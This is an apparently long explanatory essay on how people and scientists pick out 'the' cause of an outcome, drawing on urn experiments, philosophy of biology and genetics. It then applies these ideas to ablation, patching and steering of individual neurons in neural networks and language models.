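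In a follow-up, the player draws a black ball from the third urn and wins with the other two. Participants now rate the first urn highest. Quillien and Lucas can explain this because their participants stay close to what actually happened, where the player needed both of the other balls to win. Woodward has a simpler explanation. The black ball contributed nothing to the win, so people set it aside and choose the rarer of the two draws that did. The two experiments don't decide between the theories. Both theories allow the same draw to be the best candidate in one round and not in the next, because of what came out of another urn.

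### Three possible reasons for the pattern

A formula that predicts people's choices doesn't explain why anyone should choose that way. Woodward compares three possible reasons. One is that people want causes to be both necessary and sufficient, and the formula's score combines the two. But other formulas also combine them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's measure swaps the weights, and it doesn't predict the lower ratings that people give abnormal factors when either factor alone would produce the outcome. A good reason for the pattern would have to explain why the weights should be assigned as Icard and colleagues assign them.

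The second proposal is that people name the factor it would be best to intervene on. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a journal reviewer who rejects any paper that uses "and" more than three times a page. An author could have avoided rejection by getting another reviewer or by rarely using "and", but only getting another reviewer would help with the next paper. So it is useful to call the strange reviewer the cause. In Woodward's version, someone who wants to start a fire should bring a match, since dry leaves are probably there already. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either the match or the leaves. The match is therefore at least as good a target as the leaves, whatever the goal. When either of two diseases would kill a patient, the same reasoning favours naming the more common one as the cause, because preventing it saves more people.

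The third explanation, which Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, is that people treat the question as a diagnosis. If either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms, and the doctor doesn't know which is present, the more common one is the better guess. This fits cases where either factor alone is enough for the outcome, except that participants already know both are present. It is harder to apply to cases where the outcome needs both factors. People would have to ask instead what usually explains the *absence* of a fire, which is a missing match.

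The three reasons lead to the same choice in most of the experiments, so Woodward looks for a case that separates them. Malnutrition seldom kills by itself, but it can kill in combination with any of many infections. Malnutrition is more common than any one infection, and a given death needed both, so under the formula the cause is the infection. Coroners would very likely write the infection on the death certificate too. Under the intervention account, the cause is instead malnutrition. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population is malnourished and that each of 20 deadly infections independently strikes 5 per cent of people, killing only the malnourished. About 19.2 per cent of the population would die. Eradicating one infection would reduce this only to 18.7 per cent, because the survivors would still be exposed to the other 19, whereas ending malnutrition would prevent all the deaths.

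Woodward knows of no experiment on what people say about such cases, but suspects that many would agree with the coroner. He argues that they should name malnutrition as the cause if their aim is to prevent deaths. The coroner's answer is still correct if the question is what distinguished this patient from malnourished people who survived.

Another result is a problem for all three. In some of Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, the third ball needed a hit from both of the others, and the blockers stopped both. Either blocker alone would have prevented the outcome, so the formula ranks the more common event higher, as in any other either-or case. Here that event is the stopping of the ball that usually got stopped. But participants showed no preference, choosing each ball half the time. Woodward suggests that they were thinking about how to make the same thing happen again, and either blocker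 would be enough for that. But when one hit was enough and both balls got past, either ball would also have been enough to make the same thing happen again, and participants did have a preference. Woodward's explanation works only if people switch from one goal to the other, and he doesn't explain why they would.

### Explaining as a way of helping someone

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, assume that many factors count equally as causes and ask which one a speaker would mention to help the listener. In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether such a fire needs the thatch alone, the drought alone, both, or either one. He considers the four possibilities equally likely, so he starts out 75 per cent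 sure that thatch can play a part.

Suppose that the fire in fact needed both. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the drought alone, and leaves Bob certain that thatch matters. "Because there was a drought" rules out the thatch alone, and his confidence that thatch matters *falls* to 67 per cent. Both answers are true, but the second makes him less likely to replace a roof that puts him in danger. Harding and colleagues define how good an explanation $m$ is by what it does for the listener:

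$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \text{expected reward after hearing } m - \text{expected reward without it}$$

In the full model, the listener also considers why the speaker chose this answer over others, and the speaker takes into account the effort of producing and understanding it.

Most people who ask "why?" aren't making a decision as definite as Bob's, so Harding and colleagues use a general stand-in called a manipulation game. The listener chooses one factor, then faces situations drawn at their usual frequencies and scores a point whenever changing that factor would change the outcome. If a fire needs both a spark and leaves, changing the spark makes a difference whenever there are leaves, which is 90 per cent of the time. Changing the leaves makes a difference only 10 per cent of the time. If either is enough, the two figures swap. The scores therefore match how people rank the causes, and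 the game gives the intervention account a clear definition of "best". But the game alone doesn't reproduce people's ratings of Billy, because his score depends on how often Suzy is in the room, not on whether he has permission to be there.

If speakers choose causes in a regular way, listeners should be able to infer from the choice how the causes produce the outcome. For example, if listeners know that sparks are rare and dry leaves are common, and they hear that a fire started because of the leaves, they have reason to suspect that the leaves could have caught fire without the spark. *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) reports a test of this in which participants tried to work out the hidden rule that turned draws from urns into outcomes. Those who heard which draw someone had selected as the cause came significantly closer to the rule than those who saw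 only the draws and outcomes, or who got other information about which draws were causally relevant.

### Regular but possibly mistaken

These experiments undermine Mill's charge that people pick causes capriciously, at least for simple cases. People's choices depend in a predictable way on how common each factor is, what the rules are and how the factors combine. Predictable choices can still be wrong, as when gamblers at a roulette table expect a run of reds to end. Gamblers can check their bets against the wheel, but in most of these studies people rated how far they agreed with a statement, and there was no independent standard for the right answer. For malnutrition, Woodward uses the aim of preventing deaths as the standard. Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that people's criteria tend to point towards good interventions, and they accept that the criteria will sometimes miss the best one.

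Some of the patterns in how people pick causes are also unwelcome in a scientific claim. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights reached different causal judgments about acts intended to end a pregnancy. A judgment that depends on the moral views of the person making it isn't a good way to report how something works.

Most of the evidence comes from short stories and animations with two factors, each either present or absent, and an outcome that follows with certainty. Woodward does not cover how scientists select causes, because comparable experiments are lacking. In many of the studies, participants also answer questions about one factor at a time or have to choose between two, but *Plural Causes* shows that people can pick out several events together as the main cause. The findings therefore give little support to the idea that an explanation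 should name exactly one cause.

Ablation and steering can measure whether a component of a language model is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but the formula from Icard and colleagues weights those two results by how often the component is active. Arora and colleagues' "say a capital" neuron might be active on most prompts in a set of geography questions but on very few pages of ordinary web text, so its score could change a great deal between datasets even though the model stays the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the two test results separately, along with the dataset. Readers may also infer from the word "responsible", as participants in the urn study did, that the neuron is the unusual ingredient in a joint effect. If the researchers chose the neuron because it had the highest attribution score, their choice gives readers no grounds for that inference.

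## How do scientists choose which cause to name?

Doctors agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that a bacterium causes tuberculosis, although every case of either disease also depends on many other things. Several philosophers of science have tried to identify the shared standards behind this agreement. Most accept that the choice of cause depends partly on scientists' interests, but they disagree about how much it depends on the facts.

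### Control over a disease

Ross argues in *Causal Control* that medical researchers select causes based on the control those causes offer over a disease. They first choose a contrast to explain, usually between the disease's presence and its absence in living human patients. They ask about the disease in general, not about one person's case.

They then discard every factor that gives no control over this contrast, that is, every factor that isn't causally relevant to it in Woodward's sense. Vitamin C passes this test for scurvy, but oxygen fails because a patient needs it both to have scurvy and to be alive without scurvy. Removing it would kill the patient rather than cure them. Someone who wants to stop a match from lighting has far more options, such as chopping it up or throwing it in the sea.

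Ablation needs the same restriction, because a model that has lost so many neurons that it outputs gibberish no longer answers "Austin" either.

More than one factor can pass this test. Lack of sleep weakens the immune system and so makes seasonal flu more likely, yet nobody calls it the cause of flu. The virus offers better control in three ways, which Ross calls specific, probable and stable. Control is specific when all or most cases of a disease share the cause. Every case of that flu involves the virus, so acting on it could affect all of them. Control is probable because acting on the virus is very likely to prevent the illness in each case, and stable because this holds for people with very different genes and surroundings. Woodward and Waters use "specific" in a different sense.

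People whose illnesses have the same cause can have different symptoms. One person with tuberculosis may have only a dry cough while another has night sweats and weight loss, but both have the bacterium. Good control can also depend on more than one factor. In phenylketonuria (PKU), the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food, and the build-up harms the developing brain. The disease requires both a mutation in one gene and phenylalanine in the diet. Ross thinks doctors cite both because together they give more probable control than either does alone. Researchers know of many gene variants relevant to schizophrenia, but none makes the illness very probable, and doctors don't call any of them the cause.

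General paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects the brain, looks like a counterexample. Only about a third of untreated patients develop it, yet doctors say that the syphilis bacterium causes it. Ross replies that general paresis is better understood as a set of symptoms than as a disease in its own right. The disease is syphilis, and the bacterium does have probable control over that. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the effect from general paresis to syphilis.

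Doctors often change the effect by redefining the disease. Parkinson's disease seems to arise from different combinations of causes in different patients, and researchers have responded either by searching for a process that all the cases share or by proposing to split the category. Ross accepts that causes and disease categories influence each other, and that this makes it easier to select a cause for diseases than for many other things. Some of the agreement among doctors therefore comes from how they define diseases. Interpretability researchers usually define a behaviour, such as naming a state capital, by the model's output, so they have no similar reason to expect that all its instances share an internal cause.

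### What actually differs

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, chooses among causes by looking at which ones vary. Frühstückl (2025), in *Interactive causes and causal selection*, illustrates the idea with a box of matches. Someone strikes some of the matches, and only those light. Striking can explain the difference, but oxygen can't, because it surrounds all the matches.

Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets out Waters's definition in full. X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if and only if:

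1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
2. Y actually varies among the individuals in the population.
3. The relation between X and Y holds across the values that other variables actually take there.
4. The actual variation in X fully accounts for the actual variation in Y.

The fourth condition has three parts. First, individuals with the same value of X must have the same value of Y. Second, the differences in Y would have to disappear if every individual were given the value of X that one of them actually has. Third, giving some individuals another individual's value of any other variable must not change Y. If X accounts for only part of the variation, it is *an* actual difference maker. For example, if one of the struck matches was damp and failed to light, striking and dampness are both actual difference makers. Oxygen is only a potential difference maker, because it would make a difference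 if it varied, but it doesn't vary in this box.

Waters's own example comes from experiments on eye colour in fruit flies. Many factors could have changed the flies' eye colour, but only one gene varied in the experimental population in a way that affected it. Waters grants that geneticists' interests led them to ask about eye colour in those flies. He thinks these interests determine only which effect they study, and that once they have specified an actual difference in a real population, the facts determine its cause.

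Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees with most of this but argues that the choice of population both specifies the effect and limits which values the possible causes can take. For example, the lack of some protein might also change a fly's eye colour, but no fly in the experiment lacked it. Geneticists who chose a population in which some flies lacked the protein could find a different actual difference maker for the same trait.

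This is a good objection to the claim that the facts alone determine which cause to name. It implies that the choice depends on the population considered, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because oxygen is still the wrong answer for the box of matches.

### Stability, proportionality and specificity

Woodward distinguishes three further ways in which causal relations differ, all of which can affect which cause scientists choose to name. *Coherent causal control* (Weber, 2022) briefly defines them.

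Stability is the range of conditions under which a causal relation holds. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a woman called Samantha who lives in a deeply racist society that denies an education to anyone with dark skin. Samantha's genes give her dark skin, so she never learns to read. Her genes are causally relevant to her illiteracy, but the relation would no longer hold if the discrimination ended. A cause can therefore make an effect very probable in one setting even though the relation between them is unstable. Judging stability also means deciding which settings matter. Vitamin C deficiency causes scurvy in people of all kinds across the inhabited world, and doctors don't care what it would do in places with too little oxygen for people to survive.

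A description of a cause is proportional if it includes everything about the cause that is relevant to the effect and nothing else. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, discusses a fire in a factory from which workers normally remove the oxygen. Investigators would explain the fire by citing the substantial amount of oxygen in the building. They wouldn't list the molecules that took part, even if they could, because a different set would have fed the fire just as well. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, notes that many philosophers consider proportionality problematic or ill-defined, although some have tried to make it precise with information theory.

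Specificity, in Woodward's main sense, is how finely a cause controls its effect. In his example, a radio's on/off switch controls only whether the listener hears anything, while its tuning dial controls which of many stations they hear.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on this. They measure specificity by the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect:

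$$I(\hat{C};E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, before we know how an experimenter has set the cause, and $H(E \mid \hat{C})$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know. The hat means that the experimenter sets $C$ by intervention rather than observing it. For $n$ equally likely outcomes, the uncertainty is $\log_2 n$ bits.

Suppose that the switch is equally likely to be on or off, and that its position always determines whether there is sound. There are two equally likely outcomes, and knowing the position removes all uncertainty about them:

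$$I = \log_2 2 - 0 = 1\ \text{bit}$$

Now leave the radio on, and suppose that the dial has eight equally likely positions, each tuned to a different station:

$$I = \log_2 8 - 0 = 3\ \text{bits}$$

Both results depend on the positions being equally likely. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If the dial is on one station 93 per cent of the time and on each of the other seven 1 per cent of the time, its specificity falls to about 0.56 bits. That is less than the switch's 1 bit, even though the radio hasn't changed. Specificity measures the control the dial could give if we treat all eight positions as equally likely, and the difference the dial makes in practice if we use the listener's habits.

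### The dispute over genes

Much of this work grew out of an argument about whether biologists should treat genes as special. Everyone agrees that genes cannot build anything without the rest of the cell and its environment. Supporters of developmental systems theory, including Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, argued that biologists therefore have no good reason to describe genes as a program and everything else as machinery that runs it. Philosophers call the claim that genes have no privileged causal role the causal parity thesis.

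Waters answers that genes and machinery contribute differently to the variety of proteins in a cell. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, which serves as the template. In bacteria, the sequences vary from one protein to the next while the machinery that reads them stays much the same, so Waters concludes that the sequence is the actual difference maker for the order of amino acids in the protein. In animals and plants, cells can also cut and rejoin the RNA in different ways, so the factors that control the cutting are actual difference makers too. Waters still treats DNA as special because it is more specific. Different changes to its sequence would change the product in many different ways, whereas RNA polymerase, the enzyme that makes the copy, acts more like a switch.

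Weber objects that some cells and experiments lack the variation that Waters needs. In work that helped to crack the genetic code, Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg gave a cell extract artificial RNA made of a single repeated unit. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin. The sequence doesn't vary in either case, so it can't be an actual difference maker, but biologists describe its role just as they do elsewhere. Waters could reply that genes seem special only because sequences do vary in most cells. Weber would rather change the test and measure specificity over the changes that "biologically normal" interventions could produce. He counts an intervention as normal if natural processes such as mutation could also bring it about and the cell or organism would survive it.

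The survival condition resembles Ross's insistence on living patients. The other condition is a more doubtful guide to what scientists do. Baxter (2019) replies in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* that geneticists often make changes far from normal, and that these frequently lead to new technologies. Interpretability researchers likewise learn from steering a component to values it rarely or never takes on ordinary text. Such experiments can reveal what the component is able to do, even if they are a poor guide to what it usually does.

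Lisa Gannett explains the focus on genes more pragmatically. As Ross describes her view, scientists select the causes they have succeeded in manipulating. Ross objects that doctors call certain gene variants the causes of diseases even though they can't safely change those variants in patients. Ross focuses instead on what would happen if someone changed the gene. Her example shows that scientists don't need to have succeeded in manipulating a gene to call it a cause, but such success could still influence which genes they look at.

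Farrell (2023), in *Causal selection in context*, a paper she revised in 2025, argues that it does. She first shows that specificity and genes often come apart:

- When biologists exposed wood frog tadpoles to gradually increasing numbers of predators, the tadpoles' body size changed in similarly small steps. The cause is specific, but it isn't a gene.
- Huntington's disease has a genetic cause that isn't specific, since a person either has the mutation or doesn't, and either gets the disease or doesn't.
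- In PKU, the severity of symptoms varies finely with how much phenylalanine a person eats, and depends less regularly on which mutation they have. Diet is the more specific cause, yet people classify PKU as a genetic disease.

Ross says doctors cite the mutation and the diet together as causes of PKU, while Farrell says they mainly select the mutation. Both can be right if doctors mention diet when they explain the disease but not when they classify it. Either way, doctors don't always put the most specific cause first.

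There may be no specific cause to select inside the cell. Farrell draws on work by Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz, who found that cells mostly vary their gene products by combining regulatory factors in different ways, and seldom by changing the DNA sequence. The combination determines the product precisely, although each factor may have only a few states. Similarly, a group of components in a neural network could control an answer precisely even if no single component does.

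Ross holds that scientists' interests determine their aim, and that once the aim is fixed, which cause to name is a matter of fact. Farrell replies that scientists set their aims partly according to the control they expect to have, which depends on their tools and on earlier results. Geneticists can reduce a gene's activity by degrees (knockdown) or stop it entirely (knockout), so they tend to ask questions they can answer with those tools. Philosophers who study successful explanations then find many genetic ones and take their common features for general standards of good explanation. Farrell calls this a kind of sampling bias, because philosophers can study only the successful explanations that scientists have produced.

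Her argument weakens the inference from "scientists usually name causes of this kind" to "causes of this kind explain best". She doesn't conclude that explanations in genetics are unjustified. If a gene gives stable control over a trait, it does so regardless of why someone chose to study it.

### Two kinds of background condition

So far, every factor has been either a selected cause or part of the background. Frühstückl thinks this lumps together conditions with different roles. He distinguishes enabling conditions, which allow another cause to have its effect at all, from modifying conditions, which change the size of that effect or whether it is positive or negative.

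A simple equation shows the difference. Suppose that

$$Y = aX + bZ + cXZ$$

so that raising X by one unit changes Y by $a + cZ$. If this is positive for some values of Z and zero for others, Z is an enabler. For example, a drug may help only patients with a certain gene variant. If $a + cZ$ changes in size, or from positive to negative, Z is a modifier. Fertiliser may help plants in slightly acidic soil and harm them in very acidic or alkaline soil, so acidity modifies its effect.

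Frühstückl's rule is to cite modifiers as part of the cause and leave enablers in the background. His main case is giant bamboo, which people brought from China to Japan, where it has spread from abandoned plantations into nearby forests. Shade from native trees protects the bamboo from damage and helps it spread where light is strong and temperatures are low, but dense shade holds it back in warmer places. Cutting down trees could slow the bamboo in a cold forest and speed it up in a warm one, so a forester who treats temperature as background could end up helping the bamboo spread.

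The distinction is less clear for fire. Oxygen enables a spark to start a fire, but if sparks are the only source of ignition, a spark equally enables oxygen to do so. Frühstückl points out that oxygen also enables lightning and focused sunlight to start fires, whereas oxygen doesn't need a spark in particular. He answers the objection that hydrogen can burn in chlorine without oxygen by saying that a condition is an enabler only within a particular mechanism, and a different mechanism may have different enablers. He also accepts that a condition can play both roles, because a fire needs a minimum of oxygen and burns hotter with more. His rule therefore requires researchers to know the mechanism fairly well before they name a cause.

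In Woodward's radio example, people tend to treat the switch as background, which Woodward attributes to its being less specific than the dial. Frühstückl says instead that the switch is background because the dial has no effect while the radio is off. A binary factor that reversed another factor's effect would count as background by Woodward's standard but would deserve a mention by Frühstückl's.

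Franklin-Hall notes that explanations also omit conditions such as oxygen, which she calls horizontal omission, and fine physical detail such as which molecules burned, which she calls vertical omission. She explains both by a trade-off between abstraction and stability, though many philosophers think they need separate accounts. On her view, a good explanation states as little as it can while still citing enough to make the effect hold up across different circumstances. Oxygen is nearly always present, so mentioning it usually adds words without making the explanation more reliable. In the factory without oxygen, mentioning it improves the explanation enough to justify the extra words, but a list of molecules never does. Weber argues that her account doesn't answer the parity thesis, but it has the advantage of not assuming that the best explanation names exactly one cause.

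### Selecting several causes together

Most of the philosophical examples involve a single selected cause, but explanations in biology rarely do. *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept* (Ross, 2018) discusses glycolysis, the process by which cells break down the sugar glucose for energy. Biologists describe it as ten chemical steps that turn glucose into pyruvate, each sped up by an enzyme. They compare it to an assembly line, in which each worker modifies the product and passes it on.

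Ross identifies three features of such a pathway. First, each substance causally controls the production of the next. Second, much of the material at one step carries over into the next, so biologists can label the glucose and track where it goes. Third, the steps come in a fixed order that many systems share, including nearly all living things in the case of glycolysis.

Speed also matters. Some of the reactions would happen without enzymes, but too slowly to be useful to a living cell. In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, Ross (2026) lists speed, strength (which she earlier called probable control) and stability as the kinds of control that biologists prefer. She also argues that naming the right starting point gives only a partial explanation. Saying that lactose switches on certain bacterial genes is informative, but a better explanation adds that lactose removes a protein blocking those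 genes, which lets RNA polymerase copy them. Each step is another place where someone could interrupt the process.

A circuit in a language model is somewhat like a pathway, since researchers describe it as components that pass information on in order. But the glycolysis pathway is nearly the same in a lion and a dandelion, whereas researchers usually establish a circuit in one model on one kind of prompt. Frühstückl adds that many processes aren't pathways at all. The spread of bamboo, for example, has no fixed sequence of steps, only factors that change one another's effects.

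Scientists can have reason to single out a factor because it coordinates many others. Weber (2022) gives the example of insulin, which after a meal makes organs take up glucose, stimulates the production of fat and inhibits its breakdown. These changes fit together because they all help the body store energy. Weber calls this coherent causal control and argues that it differs from specificity, since a coordinating factor may have only two states. Scientists would have a similar reason to name a component of a model that switched on many others in a way that produced one orderly behaviour, even if the component offered no fine control.

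### Prompts as a population

Waters wrote about organisms and cells, but we can also apply his test to a trained language model if we treat a set of prompts as the population and each run of the model on a prompt as an individual. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same on every run, while its activations differ. The weights are like the oxygen around the matches. Every output depends on them, but they can't account for differences between outputs, so they are only potential difference makers. The actual difference makers must be among the prompts and the resulting activations, which do vary.

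Patching closely fits Waters's definition. To test whether a factor is an actual difference maker, we give one individual the value that another actually has. Patching does this by copying a component's activation from one prompt's run into another's. If a researcher instead sets a neuron to zero, and it isn't at zero on any of the prompts, a change in the output shows only that the neuron is a potential difference maker.

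Under this definition, a component is *the* actual difference maker only if giving it the same activation on every prompt makes all the outputs the same, and patching any other component between runs changes no output. A single neuron is very unlikely to meet both conditions when many components contribute to an answer. A neuron that changes some of the outputs is *an* actual difference maker, probably one of many.

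Which components count as actual difference makers depends on the prompts, which act as a causal field in Mackie's sense. If every prompt asks for the capital of a state, and the "say a capital" neuron is equally active on all of them, it isn't an actual difference maker. A researcher might then replace half of the prompts with questions asking for the name of the state. If the neuron is inactive on those, patching it may change some answers from capitals to states, which would make it an actual difference maker. As Northcott argued about the flies, the choice of population determines both which differences need explaining and which components vary enough to explain them.

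A researcher could compare different models, for example by giving the same prompt to a model before and after further training. Because the weights changed and the prompt stayed the same, the researcher can name the change in the weights as the cause of the new answer and treat the prompt as a background condition.

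## What does it show if changing one neuron changes the behaviour?

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Claims about a single component of a language model are hard to check because nobody has an independent account of how the model works. Engineers do have such an account of a computer chip, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console.

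The chip has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as stopped if its first frame never appeared. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest, about 1,565, made no difference.

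The evidence about the 186 transistors is excellent by the usual standards. The experimenters changed only one part at a time, the simulation is deterministic, and each change stopped one game and did not affect the other two. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any game might use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a digit when the chip adds, and only Donkey Kong needs this carry while it starts up. Disabling it would stop only Donkey Kong, but the transistor's function would still be arithmetic, so it would be misleading to call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

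The transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong in this test, but it is a mistake to infer its function from the one behaviour that failed. Whether a transistor looks specific to one game also depends on which games the experimenters try. If they had tried only Donkey Kong, every transistor the game needed would have looked specific to it. With thirty games instead of three, some of the 186 would probably have turned out to matter for other games too.

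The 1,560 transistors whose disabling stopped every game reveal little about any particular game. The philosopher Lauren Ross's point about oxygen applies here too, since depriving patients of it would reveal little about scurvy. A game may also depend on a transistor even if disabling it made no difference. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so a game that only ever needed it on would have run normally, whereas forcing it off might have stopped the game.

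Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that chips and brains are "not really comparable", and that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean a whole field will fail to understand the brain. A trained network also differs from a chip, because no engineer assigned its neurons their functions. But these are objections to the study's broader pessimism about neuroscience. The narrower point needs only one clear case of a part that is necessary for one behaviour but has a more general function.

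Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have linked a failure to a specific operation if they had been able to make the chip repeat only that operation. The equivalent for a language model is a set of prompts that differ in only one step of the task.

### The sentiment neuron

Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five they show are not directly related to brightness. An early claim about a language model began with a similar match. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe a model they trained at OpenAI to predict the next character in over 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one character at a time and updates a running state, in this case 4,096 numbers.

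One of these numbers took clearly different values after positive and negative reviews. The researchers classified film reviews correctly 92.30 per cent of the time using this number alone, and 92.88 per cent of the time using all 4,096. They took the small difference to suggest that this one unit represents almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

They also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the model wrote reviews, and the sentiment of the reviews changed to match. Some negative reviews still contained positive sentences, possibly because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews in the training data by more than five to one. The evidence consists of sample reviews, without a success rate, but it shows that changing this unit can be enough to change the sentiment of the text.

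Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the unit really holds almost all the information. They trained classifiers on the same model's final state with every unit included, with the sentiment neuron deleted, and with the sentiment neuron alone. The classifiers had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
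| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Radford and colleagues were right that the other units add little to what the sentiment neuron provides, but those units could still hold the same information.

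Neither paper shows whether the model needs the unit to write positive reviews, because neither reports removing it while the model writes. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted it from the classifier's input after the model had finished reading, and trained a new classifier each time. That tests where the information is, whereas fixing the unit's value during writing tests what the model does with it.

The name "sentiment neuron" may also overstate what the unit does. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Terrible" to the end of each Amazon review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.38 to 48.01 per cent. The model's final state evidently depends heavily on the last few words. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as tracking the *local* sentiment of a review, which is a narrower function than judging the whole review.

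When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed, so the original wasn't an accident of one training run. But such a neuron may be typical only of that kind of network. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that across a range of large language models, a single direction mostly captures sentiment and is causally relevant to the output. A direction usually combines many neurons.

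### Are readable neurons more important?

The sentiment neuron attracted attention because people could tell what it responded to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network relies more on such units than on ones that respond to a confusing mixture of things. They studied image classifiers and scored each unit by how far its activity is confined to one class of image:

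$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8, while a unit equally active on every class scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did. In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, though most of this relationship came from the early layers. They warn that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading.

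Measuring damage across all classes at once can hide a large effect on one class. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and one unit is indispensable for a single class. Removing it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined the classes separately and found that some units do matter for particular classes. These units' effects were also more concentrated on a few classes than those of random directions.

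Even so, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, describes a comparison between each unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any one class. The correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

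Removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and they instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need to learn selective units and sometimes perform worse with them.

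All these networks classify images, and Morcos and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to units that represent features other than classes. But the results are a good reason not to treat a clear label as evidence that a unit is important.

### The "say a capital" neuron

The case for the "say a capital" neuron rests on steering as well as on its readable label. Arora and colleagues tried nine strengths, from 0 to 2 times the neuron's normal activation, and for most of the 50 questions (they give no exact count) they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state. They conclude that individual neurons can play "a significant and interpretable role" in a model's behaviour, and they take the result as evidence that the model gets from the state to its capital in its internal activations.

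The first conclusion is well supported. If setting the neuron to zero changes the answer from the capital to the state while the rest of the model runs as usual, the model needed that neuron to answer with the capital on that prompt. If the capital is still the top answer, the neuron wasn't necessary there.

Testing whether the neuron is sufficient requires a different experiment, such as switching it on in a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital and seeing whether the model names one. Multiplying the neuron's activation can't switch it on if the activation is zero.

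The evidence about function is better than it was for the Donkey Kong transistor, because the language model gave a sensible wrong answer, as if it had stopped one step early, while the chip just failed to start the game. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues also steered each of their six groups of neurons, at a strength chosen for that group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups therefore seem to affect different steps. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, although its neurons also had high attribution scores and readable labels.

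The 50 questions are all about US state capitals and share one style, so they have the same weakness as the three video games. The neuron's automatic label is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", but the neuron might also matter for the capitals of countries, or for choosing a specific answer over a more general one. Testing it on prompts of both kinds would help distinguish these functions.

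### Sufficient sets of neurons

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, search directly for sufficiency. They look for the smallest set of neurons that, when held at chosen values, keeps the model's next token the same even if the prompt changes. They measure this with what they call precision:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(r,x) = P\big(f(x' \mid do(r)) = f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the token the model produces for the original prompt $x$, and $x'$ is a random variation of the prompt with some words deleted or replaced. The rule $r$ lists the neurons and their values, and $do(r)$ means that the experimenter holds the neurons at those values. A set of neurons counts as sufficient if its precision reaches a threshold, which Yu and colleagues put at 0.9.

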